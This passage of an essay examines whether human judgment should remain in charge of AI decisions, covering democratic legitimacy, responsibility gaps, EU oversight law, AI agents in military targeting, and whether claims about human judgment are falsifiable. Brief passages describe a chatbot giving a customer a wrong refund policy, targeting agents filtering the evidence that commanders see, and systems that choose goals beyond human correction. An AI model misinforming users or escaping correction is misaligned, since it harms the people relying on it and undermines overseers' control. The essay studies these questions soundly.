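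Human courts also meet the ideal only loosely. A judge who has always been rich is unlikely ever to stand trial for stealing food. The argument therefore supports juries drawn from the whole population more strongly than it supports professional judges. It does give a reason to want human judges, but better outcomes could still outweigh that reason.

### Amodei's comparison with autocracy

Amodei argues more broadly against government by AI in his post of 25 November 2026, which NDTV Profit reproduces. He writes that since ancient times, advocates of autocracy have claimed that it leads to better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks people should refuse to trade self-government for efficiency even if it is true. He writes that the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

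Someone who would reject a wise and efficient dictator but accept a wise and efficient machine has to explain why, and could point to two differences. Dictators tend to use power for their own benefit, whereas a machine might have no interests of its own. A dictator also sets himself above his fellow citizens, and people may find it less degrading to obey a machine that was never their equal. The argument against autocracy therefore applies only partly to machines. For example, someone who opposes dictators only because they abuse power has no objection to a machine that would not abuse it.

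The loss of self-government does carry over, because the people no longer decide in either case. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as living without anyone who could interfere arbitrarily in one's life, even if they never do. Rost applies this to AI and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions. He doubts that better institutions could solve this problem if the machine were permanently far more capable than the people it governed. Courts, legislatures and shutdown procedures normally act as separate checks, but here they would all depend on people's ability to oversee the same machine, so they would tend to fail together.

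Amodei distinguishes governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He expects automation to save many lives, but would consider limits on AI building its own successors. Calculating a tax bill from published rates, for example, is a task, while choosing the rates is governing. If officials adopted a system's proposed rates every year without being able to question them, they would be letting it govern, even though its formal role was to advise.

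### Ball's defence of human primacy

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, defends human rule on different grounds. According to The Harvard Salient, he argued in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October that humanity's history of building society and civilisation justifies its continued control over world events. In his view, AI systems may join the conversation but must recognise that it is a human one. Ball calls this attitude "human chauvinism".

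The Salient agrees that people should stay in charge, but objects that Ball does not explain what makes human rule good. It reads him as valuing human activity only because it is human. Ball hopes that AI will expand human knowledge, but The Salient argues that more knowledge would not make people care about freedom or one another. It would rather use AI to help people become freer and more virtuous.

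Ball's appeal to history does not explain how people alive today, who did not build most of their civilisation, inherited the right to control it. And if AI systems did most of the building over the next century, the same reasoning would begin to support giving them control.

The Salient's remedy creates a different problem, because if virtue justifies human rule, a more virtuous machine would have a better claim to rule. Estlund could also ask why virtue would give the machine authority over anyone. The right-to-decide argument avoids this problem because it does not require people to rule well. It treats a community somewhat like a competent adult, who may run her own life without first proving that she is virtuous. One can therefore accept a community's right to decide and still condemn how it uses that authority, such as to persecute a minority.

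The argument also differs from chauvinism because it might eventually include AI systems. It gives the right to those whom a decision binds, so if AI systems came to have interests of their own and had to live under the law, they might have a claim to a share in making it. Ball's view, as the Salient reports it, would still put human interests and decisions first.

### Voting to hand over authority

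If the right to decide belongs to the people, they could presumably use it to put an AI system in charge. A vote would authorize the system to decide, which expertise alone cannot do. Democracies already delegate power to unelected central bankers and judges. As long as voters could monitor, overrule and dismiss the system, the right-to-decide argument gives no general reason to forbid such a vote.

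An irrevocable vote is different because it still binds people after the electorate has changed. Suppose 60% of voters choose to give a system permanent control of taxation, and 2% of the electorate is replaced each year as older people die and younger ones reach voting age. After 25 years, only about half the electorate would have taken part in the vote, and about 30% would have voted in favour. The rest would live under a decision they had opposed or never had a chance to vote on.

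Constitutions also bind people who never voted for them, but most can be amended. Those that forbid certain amendments, as Germany's does to protect its basic democratic principles, usually do so to preserve later citizens' power to govern themselves. An irrevocable handover of decisions to AI would take that power away. Mill's objection to selling oneself into slavery applies with more force to such a handover, because voters would be giving away their descendants' freedom as well as their own.

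A supporter could reply that self-government includes the power to make binding commitments, as countries do by treaty, and that a people who may never bind themselves are less free. But a country can usually leave a treaty, even if leaving does it harm, and it still governs itself while the treaty is in force. An irrevocable vote would itself be an act of self-government, but it would end self-government on that subject.

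Raz's theory also gives the vote limited weight. As Kirby explains, Raz thinks consent can rarely justify an authority that does not already serve its subjects well. At most, it can justify one that narrowly falls short. If the system later began to serve people badly, the original vote would not make it legitimate.

Voters could avoid most of these problems by giving the system a mandate that ended after, say, ten years unless they renewed it. The mandate would have to be revocable in practice as well as in law. If nobody could run the tax system without the AI by the tenth year, voters would have the legal right to end the mandate, but they would lose a working tax system by doing so.

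### Whose control "human control" is

Keeping AI under human control does not mean that the public controls it. The newsletter Obsolete makes this point against Amodei, arguing that nobody voted for such powerful AI and that a legitimate democratic process would start by asking whether to build it at all. Anthropic ran an exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to revise Claude's constitution, and about 1,000 Americans took part. But the companies decide whether and how to use such contributions, so Obsolete compares the exercise to market research.

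Amodei has called for public control, but not immediately. Obsolete quotes a February interview in which he suggested that representative governments might contribute to Claude's constitution, but said he "wouldn't do this today" because legislatures are slow. In September, when CBS asked whether he would hand his company to the government, he favoured some form of joint oversight by several democracies, which he said would take years to arrange. He feared that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. Obsolete replies that, by his own account, AI powerful enough to gravely threaten national security could arrive as soon as next year.

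Ball's position is open to a similar objection. According to the Salient, he would restrict knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. The Salient argues that people would then lose their freedom to a monopoly instead of to machines.

The objection extends the right-to-decide argument to the companies rather than weakening it. Skill at building AI does not give a company the right to rule, just as skill at governing does not give a machine that right. Amodei's comparison with autocracy shows at most that AI should not govern people, which leaves open who should govern AI. If five executives controlled every powerful system, the demand for human control would be met even though no one else had a say.

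Obsolete goes too far in places. Its claim that the public would never vote for this technology is a prediction, and people routinely accept inventions that nobody put to a vote. Companies can reasonably say that customers choose their products, but those customers cannot consent on behalf of people who lose their jobs, or whose government comes to depend on a system they never chose. Obsolete sees some merit in handing over control where machines are better at achieving what everyone prefers, but it objects to "a tiny group of technologists" making that choice for everyone, permanently. The public would have real control only if governments could refuse or withdraw a system as well as comment on its values, and voters could remove those governments.

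## Who answers for a decision

The responsibility argument holds that some decisions need someone who can answer for them by giving reasons, accepting blame if the reasons were bad, and making amends to anyone harmed. Voters could give an AI system the right to set taxes through a revocable mandate, but that would not settle who should answer to a family bankrupted by its mistakes. An AI system can produce reasons, but it has no money of its own to pay compensation, and there is little point in blaming it unless it can understand that it did wrong and care about that. Defenders of the argument conclude that a person must make such decisions.

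The premises show only that somebody must answer for the decision, not that a person must make it. People sometimes answer for things they did not do, as when parents pay for windows that their children break, or ministers resign over the mistakes of officials they have never met. Defenders therefore need to add the premise that nobody can fairly answer for something they did not control.

### The responsibility gap

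The philosopher Andreas Matthias applied this idea to machines in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold a manufacturer responsible for a defective machine and an operator responsible for misusing a sound one. This is fair because each could have known what the machine would do and prevented it. Matthias argued that when a machine goes on learning during use, the manufacturer and operator can no longer predict what it will do, so it isn't fair to hold them responsible.

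Suppose a hospital's program learns from past cases to postpone a certain kind of scan, and a patient dies as a result. The programmers did not write that rule, the managers could not have predicted it, and the doctor did not know about it. Each has a good excuse, and nobody can sensibly blame the program. Matthias called this a responsibility gap. He thought society would have to either stop using such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover some of the harm these machines do.

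One reply is that the managers knew they were installing a program nobody could fully predict. Someone who keeps a tiger cannot escape blame by saying he did not know which visitor it would bite. This reply holds if taking the risk was reckless. But if the program saves fifty patients for each one it kills, the managers may have been right to install it, and perhaps nobody deserves blame for a death it causes. Medicine already has such deaths, as when a patient dies in a well-judged operation. The family can still reasonably demand an explanation and perhaps compensation.

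Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that a responsibility gap can be welcome. A doctor who must give the last ventilator to one of two patients may feel guilty whichever she chooses, and letting a machine decide could spare her that. But it would also leave the other patient's family with nobody to question about the choice.

### Meaningful human control

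Many people who want to prevent responsibility gaps call for "meaningful human control". In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) trace the term to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on British weapons. By 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, but governments have never agreed on a definition, and the United States has criticised the term as vague and subjective.

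Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, gave it a more exact meaning in 2018. They started from a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. A cashier who hands over money because a customer is owed a refund meets this test, and one who does so under hypnosis does not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted the theory into two conditions for control over a machine:

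- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition requires anyone to approve each action. A driverless delivery van that stops when a cyclist falls in front of it tracks its owners' reasons, because they care more about the cyclist than about delivering a parcel on time. The van would still fail the tracing condition if the engineers who understood it had left and the remaining staff did not know that it performed badly in snow. A clerk who approves every step without understanding any of them does not bring the system under meaningful control.

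The tracking condition mostly concerns whether the system behaves well, which the accuracy and verification arguments already cover. It also leaves open whose reasons count when, say, the van's owner and the cyclist disagree about a safe speed. The responsibility argument depends instead on the tracing condition, since a system could respond perfectly to human reasons while nobody answers for what it does. As systems become more capable, fewer people may understand them well enough to meet the tracing condition. But the condition need not require a full understanding of how the system works. The person should at least know when the system is unreliable, what harm it could do and when to stop using it.

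### Air Canada's chatbot

An institution can answer for a decision that none of its staff made. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the passenger Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the website ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

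Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt. The British Columbia tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one page over another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

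The tribunal found the company at fault without finding any employee at fault, so a victim can have a remedy even when there is a responsibility gap among individuals. But the case was easy because both sides could read what the chatbot had written, the loss was financial, and repayment made up for most of the harm. Money would do much less for someone imprisoned because of a faulty program.

### Blame without control

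Institutions can also avoid answering for a decision by blaming the nearest person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, a human operator who had little control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

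One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators did not realise that a valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape. Early accounts emphasised their mistakes, but a light on the control panel had misled them. It showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, not that the valve had closed.

The case of Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, is more mixed. The car's software detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash but did not identify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. American accident investigators criticised both Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone, and Uber's safety practices. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while Vasquez pleaded guilty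 to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had a real chance to prevent the death, so she was not merely a scapegoat. But she was doing a job at which people predictably fail, because their attention drifts when they rarely have to intervene.

Simply adding a human to a process can defeat the purpose of the responsibility argument. If a company gives a reviewer ten seconds per case and blames her for the errors, the people who set the time limit escape blame. Blaming her is fair only if she had effective authority to refuse.

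### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known attempt to require effective human oversight by law. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The design must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for each decision.

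As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but legislators postponed it in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit, education, policing and the courts.
- 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts.

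Legislators postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). High-risk systems already in use when the rules take effect will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

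An older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it or the person explicitly consents, but the person can then demand human intervention and contest the result. National or EU law can also authorise automated decisions, with safeguards.

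Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, it seems companies could avoid it by having a clerk sign whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Having a person at the lender sign off at the end therefore does not necessarily take the process outside Article 22.

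The European Commission has proposed loosening the rule. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a critical analysis by AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the proposal as a move away from a general ban. In April, the presidency of the Council, which represents member states, kept the ban and its limited exceptions in a compromise text. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the text clarifies that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. A bank, for example, could then automate a loan decision that its staff could have made.

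The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October. Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 remains unchanged until those negotiations produce a new law.

### Green's criticism of oversight rules

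The American scholar Ben Green thinks laws of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made without people, some stated that officials could overrule an algorithm, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies rely on, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and rarely notice an algorithm's biases.

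In his view, the policies then let governments excuse bad systems. A government can adopt a flawed algorithm and deflect questions about whether it should have used the algorithm at all by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If the algorithm does harm, the government can blame the official.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it, by showing that it is suitable for the decision and presenting evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This puts the burden on the people who choose the system, who usually have more time and power than the official using it.

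Green's criticism does not justify abolishing every right to human review. A benefits claimant whose payments stopped because a program matched her to the wrong person needs to reach someone who can correct the record, even if that person could not audit the program well. His evidence applies most strongly to rules that treat such a person as a safeguard for the whole system.

### AI agents in military targeting

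Military targeting is a hard case because mistakes are irreversible, speed is an advantage, and the people harmed can rarely sue. The December 2025 draft text from UN talks on autonomous weapons calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) argues that some uses of AI agents in the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, cannot meet that requirement even if a person approves every strike.

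Her concern is with agents built on language models that combine reports from drones, radar, intercepted messages and patrols into a single picture. A commander could tell such an agent that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and ask it to work out which. Davidovic identifies four features that make agents useful for this work and also displace human judgment:

- **Initiative:** the agent decides which sensors to use and when to consult a person.
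- **Interpretation:** it decides what conflicting reports and its own instructions mean.
- **Goal-directedness:** it divides a commander's aim into smaller goals and changes their order as events unfold.
- **Memory:** it draws on past missions, so it may treat two situations differently although they look identical to an observer.

Davidovic proposes as a minimum standard that human judgment must be part of the explanation and justification for what happened. To show why a final human decision may not meet this standard, she imagines a prosecutor who charges an innocent man. A police officer told the prosecutor that the suspect owned the right kind of gun and had been seen nearby, but left out a video that proved his alibi. The officer's choice of evidence explains the error much better than the prosecutor's decision to charge. Similarly, if a military officer approves a strike on a building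 based on evidence selected by an AI agent, the officer's judgment may explain little about why that building was hit.

One objection is that commanders have always depended on what their staff choose to show them. But if a staff officer leaves out a vital report, a tribunal can ask her why and punish her if she was negligent. If an AI agent leaves it out, there is nobody to punish unless somebody was negligent in building or using the agent. The prosecutor may also deserve some blame if she could have asked about an alibi and did not. Davidovic's argument is therefore strongest where the approving officer has no time to check the agent's summary, and weaker where the officer can inspect the original images.

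She also thinks people would need another AI tool to supervise the agent as it works, because the agent makes too many decisions too quickly. They would then be judging whether the agent was performing as expected, not whether a building is a school.

Davidovic's argument is about what such agents would do, not what they have done. She finds no public evidence that Lattice, the battle-management platform she uses as an example, relies on a language model. However, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for developing agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and recommends better testing, some controls that no language model interprets, and limits on how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome. Where people cannot exercise real judgment, she calls their approval "window dressing" that distracts from other safeguards.

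### What the United States and China said

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). In its account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

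Bessent's version would be a weak commitment even if it were written down, because an officer who presses a button after two seconds counts as "involved". Xi and President Biden reached a narrower but clearer agreement in November 2024, when both governments stated that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The Minab school strike

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish who is responsible for a decision. A strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary investigation had found the United States at fault. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every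 86 seconds, but many teams can work at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each target.

The cause of the strike on the school is still unproven. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

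Nobody outside the investigation can therefore say whether AI contributed to these deaths. If outdated intelligence was the cause, the same mistake could have happened without AI. Amodei's general description suggests that a person approved the strike, but almost nine months later the families had received no public explanation. A human decision-maker can answer for a decision, but someone with the power to demand an answer has to use it. International law makes a state responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not anyone identifies a guilty officer, but victims often have no court that can enforce this.

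### Insurance, liability and institutional sign-off

Other arrangements can do parts of the work that the responsibility argument gives to a human decision-maker.

| Arrangement | Compensation | Explanation | Someone to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Yes | None required | No |
| Company liability | Yes, if the victim can bring a claim | What a court or law demands | The company |
| Named official approves the system | Not by itself | Why the institution adopted the system | The official, for adopting it |
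| Person with effective authority decides each case | Not by itself | Why this case came out as it did | The person who decided |

Insurance is often better than blame for victims who mainly need money, because they do not have to prove that anyone was careless. But it may not make anybody more careful. Suppose a lender's system makes one serious error in 10,000 decisions, and each error costs a customer £50,000, or £5 per decision on average. An extra check costs £2 per decision and halves the errors, which saves customers £2.50. A lender that had to pay for all the harm would add the check. If only half of the victims claimed, the check would save the lender £1.25, less than it costs, so the lender would leave it out. If an insurer paid every claim and charged the same premium with or without the check, the lender would save nothing by adding it. Liability therefore works best when victims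 can discover that a system has harmed them, which is difficult if they never learn why they were refused a loan.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns liability and protects people from becoming moral crumple zones. While an authorised car is driving itself, a company must take responsibility for how it drives, and the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for it. This division is reasonable where people accept some accidents in exchange for safer roads and nobody needs to explain each driving decision.

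With institutional sign-off, a person approves the system instead of deciding each case. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the psychologist Joshua Greene says he thinks people will not mind letting machines decide, as long as people have chosen which decisions the machines make. He also warns that this becomes difficult with flexible systems, because someone who tells an assistant to solve a problem relies on many unstated limits, such as not breaking the law. American company law already uses sign-off in accounting. Since 2002, chief executives of listed companies have had to personally certify accounts that other people prepare, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.

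An executive who certifies a hiring or lending system could answer for its error rates, its known weaknesses and the decision to keep using it. That may be enough for most routine decisions, provided the executive can refuse to sign without losing her job. But it would not be enough for a defendant who wants to know why he received four years in prison, because an executive can explain only why the court bought its sentencing program. The defendant needs to hear the reasons for his own sentence from someone who accepts them and could have rejected them. A judge can give him those reasons if she has had time to study the evidence and the program's recommendation, and two minutes per file is not enough.

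## Whether the claim could ever be proved wrong

Some critics complain that no result would ever make the defenders of human judgment change their minds. Their complaint combines two charges:

- Defenders move the boundary. They say a task needs human judgment, and when an AI system does it well, they say it never needed judgment and name a harder task.
- Defenders make the claim true by definition. They use "judgment" to mean whatever people can do and machines cannot, so a machine's success shows only that the task did not involve judgment.

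Someone who moves the boundary of what requires human judgment after AI crosses it has made a real prediction and refuses to admit that it failed. Making the claim true by definition avoids that failure only because it predicts nothing that could be tested.

People have moved this boundary many times. In the eighteenth century, people saw a gift for mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, and the Marquis de Condorcet thought calculation was the basis of all intellectual operations, including judgment. Once machines could calculate, people came to regard arithmetic as mindless. In the 1920s, fourteen experts defined intelligence by abilities such as abstract thinking, solving problems, learning and adapting to new surroundings. AI systems now show all of these to an impressive degree, and newer definitions emphasise other abilities.

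People can honestly revise their view of which tasks require human judgment. Before Deep Blue, many believed that grandmaster chess required human insight, and they learned from its match with Kasparov that fast search was enough. They were right to change their minds about chess, but they should also have become less confident that the next task they named required human insight.

### Popper's criterion

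The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in 1934 that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. He admired Einstein's theory of gravity because it predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, and astronomers who measured this during the eclipse of 1919 could have found a different figure. He contrasted it with Alfred Adler's psychology, which explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority in a way that no behaviour could contradict. Adler could say that a man who pushed a child into the water to drown it and a man who died trying to save the child both needed to prove their courage.

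Whether a claim can be proved wrong depends on its wording. Deep Blue disproved the claim "No computer will ever beat the world chess champion". But nobody could disprove "There is something that only people can judge" without checking every possible task, because whenever a machine masters one, a defender can name another. Many defences of human judgment take this second form.

Popper allowed people to amend a theory after a failed prediction if the new version ruled out more possible observations than the old one, but not if the amendment merely protected the theory from the evidence. By this rule, someone who wrongly claimed that chess required human judgment may now claim that medicine does, provided she says which medical tasks she means and what result would prove her wrong.

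Popper meant falsifiability to separate science from other kinds of thought, such as mathematics, ethics and metaphysics. He did not think that unfalsifiable claims were meaningless or false. An unfalsifiable defence of human judgment is therefore not a scientific prediction, which is a serious fault only if the defender presents it as one.

### Predictions, definitions and value claims

People use the same sentence, that human judgment remains necessary, to make claims of three kinds.

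| What the speaker means | Kind of claim | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People who check an AI system make its decisions more accurate | Prediction | Trials in which the system does better alone |
| Nobody can confirm what a capable system is aiming at | Prediction about methods | A method that reliably finds hidden aims |
| Judgment is what people add that machines cannot | Definition | No observation; the definition may be useless |
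| A system that serves people takes its goals from them | Definition | No observation; people may build other systems |
| People should decide matters that bind them, even if they decide worse | Value claim | An inconsistency, or a consequence its defenders cannot accept |

Li and colleagues call human judgment "an ineliminable structural requirement", but this is partly a matter of definition, because their claim covers only systems that serve human purposes. If a system began to choose its own goals and nobody could correct it, that would not disprove the claim, because the claim would no longer apply to that system. One could argue in the same way that shareholders' judgment is ineliminable in any system that serves shareholders' purposes.

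The requirement also leaves open how much people will do. Li and colleagues sort tasks into five tiers by the oversight they need. In the first tier, which includes checking mathematical proofs, they say checks during operation can fall almost to zero. A company could meet the requirement if its directors approved one page of aims each year, kept the power to revise them and left everything else to AI. The definition supports neither the value claim that people should build only systems that serve them nor the prediction that they will.

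Parts of the framework are testable. Under the framework, anyone who adds a human check should measure how many errors it corrects and how many correct results it spoils, and publish the figures so that outsiders can verify them. A particular check could fail that test, even though the general requirement cannot.

### Schneier's line between facts and values

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, Schneier (2025), a computer security expert, separates decisions based on facts from those based on judgment. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, so people should use whichever tool answers it most accurately. He expects the best AI eventually to outperform both people and human-AI teams on such questions, as it has in chess. He thinks immigration policy has no single right answer because it depends on what a society values. He suggests that people work out the rules and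 machines apply them, sending hard cases back to people.

Schneier draws the line between human and machine roles better than most, because he concedes every factual task in advance. A machine that diagnosed all cancers perfectly would not count against his view. But he combines a value claim, that some roles "should remain exclusively human", with a prediction, that fundamental value judgments "will likely remain our domain". If governments began to let AI systems set immigration policy, the prediction would be false, but the value claim would be unaffected, because he could say that the governments had made a mistake.

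A single decision can also involve both factual questions and value judgments. An immigration minister has to find out how new arrivals affect wages and rents, and decide how much to care about refugees. A doctor reading a scan also has to decide how much suspicion justifies a biopsy. If machines took the factual jobs and people took the rest, machines would therefore still make some value judgments and people would still make some factual errors.

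In a comment on the essay, Keith Douglas asked what should happen when somebody claims that a system is better than people at judging an ethical or political matter. People could reject the claim outright, or consider it and perhaps add the matter to the list of tasks that are no longer exclusively human. If Schneier would reject any such claim without considering it, his view is that people have the authority to decide, however well they do it. If he would consider it, his view is that people are currently better judges of value, and he needs to explain how anyone could measure that.

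### Smith's line between reckoning and judgment

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew a deeper line in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Reckoning, as he uses the word, means manipulating symbols without any commitment to whether the world is as the symbols represent it. Judgment is deliberate thought, grounded in ethical commitment and suited to the situation. A system that judges must:

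- direct its thoughts at the world itself;
- tell things apart from representations of them;
- distinguish what is actual, what is possible and what is impossible;
- care about these differences, because something is at stake for it.

Suppose a route planner's map shows a bridge that a flood has destroyed. A driver who sees the gap brakes because she cares about the actual river, not the map. Smith thinks AI systems are extremely good at reckoning but lack this commitment, and he does not see how current approaches would produce it. He avoids saying that only humans could have it.

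Whether Smith's view could be proved wrong depends on what he would accept as a sign of judgment. One could test whether a system notices when its records conflict with what its sensors detect, checks the thing recorded and gives up the record. If passing such tests would count, his view is a prediction that systems of the present kind will fail them. But if a system could pass every test and still only be reckoning, because nothing mattered to it, no behaviour could show that he was wrong. He might still be right about what goes on inside the system, but a hospital could not use his view to decide which tasks to keep from it.

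Smith does not explain how to tell a task that needs judgment from one that needs only reckoning, and people disagree about this because they hold different moral views. Thomas Hobbes defined reason as "nothing but reckoning". A utilitarian, who thinks the right action is whichever produces the most well-being, could regard many moral decisions as calculations that people do badly. Smith also admits that people often fall short of his ideal. An employer choosing between a tired official and a reckoning system therefore has to ask which makes worse mistakes, and she cannot answer that just by knowing that people are capable of judgment.

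### Taste

As AI systems became able to write most software, some people in the technology industry began saying that taste would remain scarce. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, called taste "a new core skill", according to The Star's *Is taste the one thing AI can’t replace?* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article. The developer Shawn Wang argues that when anyone can turn any idea into a product, somebody has to decide which products should not exist.

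The people The Star quotes mean different things by "taste". Evan Spiegel, the head of Snap, says that taste in product design means anticipating what people want. Researchers could test this version by letting buyers choose between products picked by designers and products picked by a machine, without telling them which were which. Emily Segal, a brand consultant, says that taste needs personal idiosyncrasy and that "cookie-cutter taste is by definition bad taste". Her claim is at least partly a definition. If a machine learned to choose as well as the best designers, thousands of people would use it, its choices would become common, and they would no longer count as good taste.

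Jamey Gannon, a designer who teaches a course on using AI, doubts that she could teach anyone to have taste. But she also says that a student who watched every Wes Anderson film and spent an hour a day on the image-sharing site Pinterest would have better taste within a year. If people acquire taste by looking at many examples, it is odd to choose taste as the ability machines could never acquire, since they learn from examples too.

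Users already credit some models with taste and deny it to others. Boris Cherny, who works at Anthropic and created its coding agent, said that the company's Claude Fable 5 had "judgement, taste, and dimensionality" that earlier models lacked, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), whose writer does not work for Anthropic, finds creativity and judgment in a film that Fable 5.2 made from a single request. By contrast, thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but unwise, because it solves very hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wanted. These are the impressions of a few users, but those users treat taste and wisdom as qualities that a machine's work may or may not show, which makes taste and wisdom poor candidates for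 qualities that machines lack by nature.

The investor Will Manidis objects to the taste argument whether or not it is true, because he thinks it demotes people from creators to consumers who evaluate what machines have made. His objection is about what kind of work is worth having, so no experiment on the quality of people's choices would answer it.

### Rowe's criticism of sanctuary claims

Rowe (2025) uses the term "sanctuary claims" for assertions that AI cannot replace creativity, empathy or judgment. Defenders begin with a broad ability such as creativity, then retreat to narrower kinds of it as AI systems produce surprising work. He thinks this makes every advance in AI look like a human loss and leaves people defending what they believe only humans can do, when they could be deciding what they want from the technology.

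Rowe's main example is care, which people often say a machine cannot give because it has no feelings. He replies that a person with feelings may listen badly and leave a friend feeling neglected, while a well-designed system may listen well and leave someone feeling supported. This answers anyone who defends human care for its effects, but not a patient who wants her daughter's visits because it is her daughter who comes. If the daughter secretly sent an actor who was better company, the patient might enjoy the afternoon more, but she would not get what she wanted.

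Instead of the sanctuaries, Rowe proposes that people develop "taste", meaning skill in judging when, how and why to use AI for purposes they find meaningful. Part of this skill could itself become a sanctuary, since an AI system might learn from thousands of students which exercises they should do unaided, and advise them better than they could advise themselves. Deciding which purposes are meaningful is safer, because he treats it as a matter of human authority rather than superior skill. His criticism therefore applies to claims about what only people can do, not to claims about what they are entitled to decide.

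### Tests of AI in research work

Research is a good test of the predictive version because some of its tasks have clear answers and others require someone to decide what is worth trying. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a method for training AI. Epoch compared their inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, equivalent to one chip running for 125 days, and no internet access.

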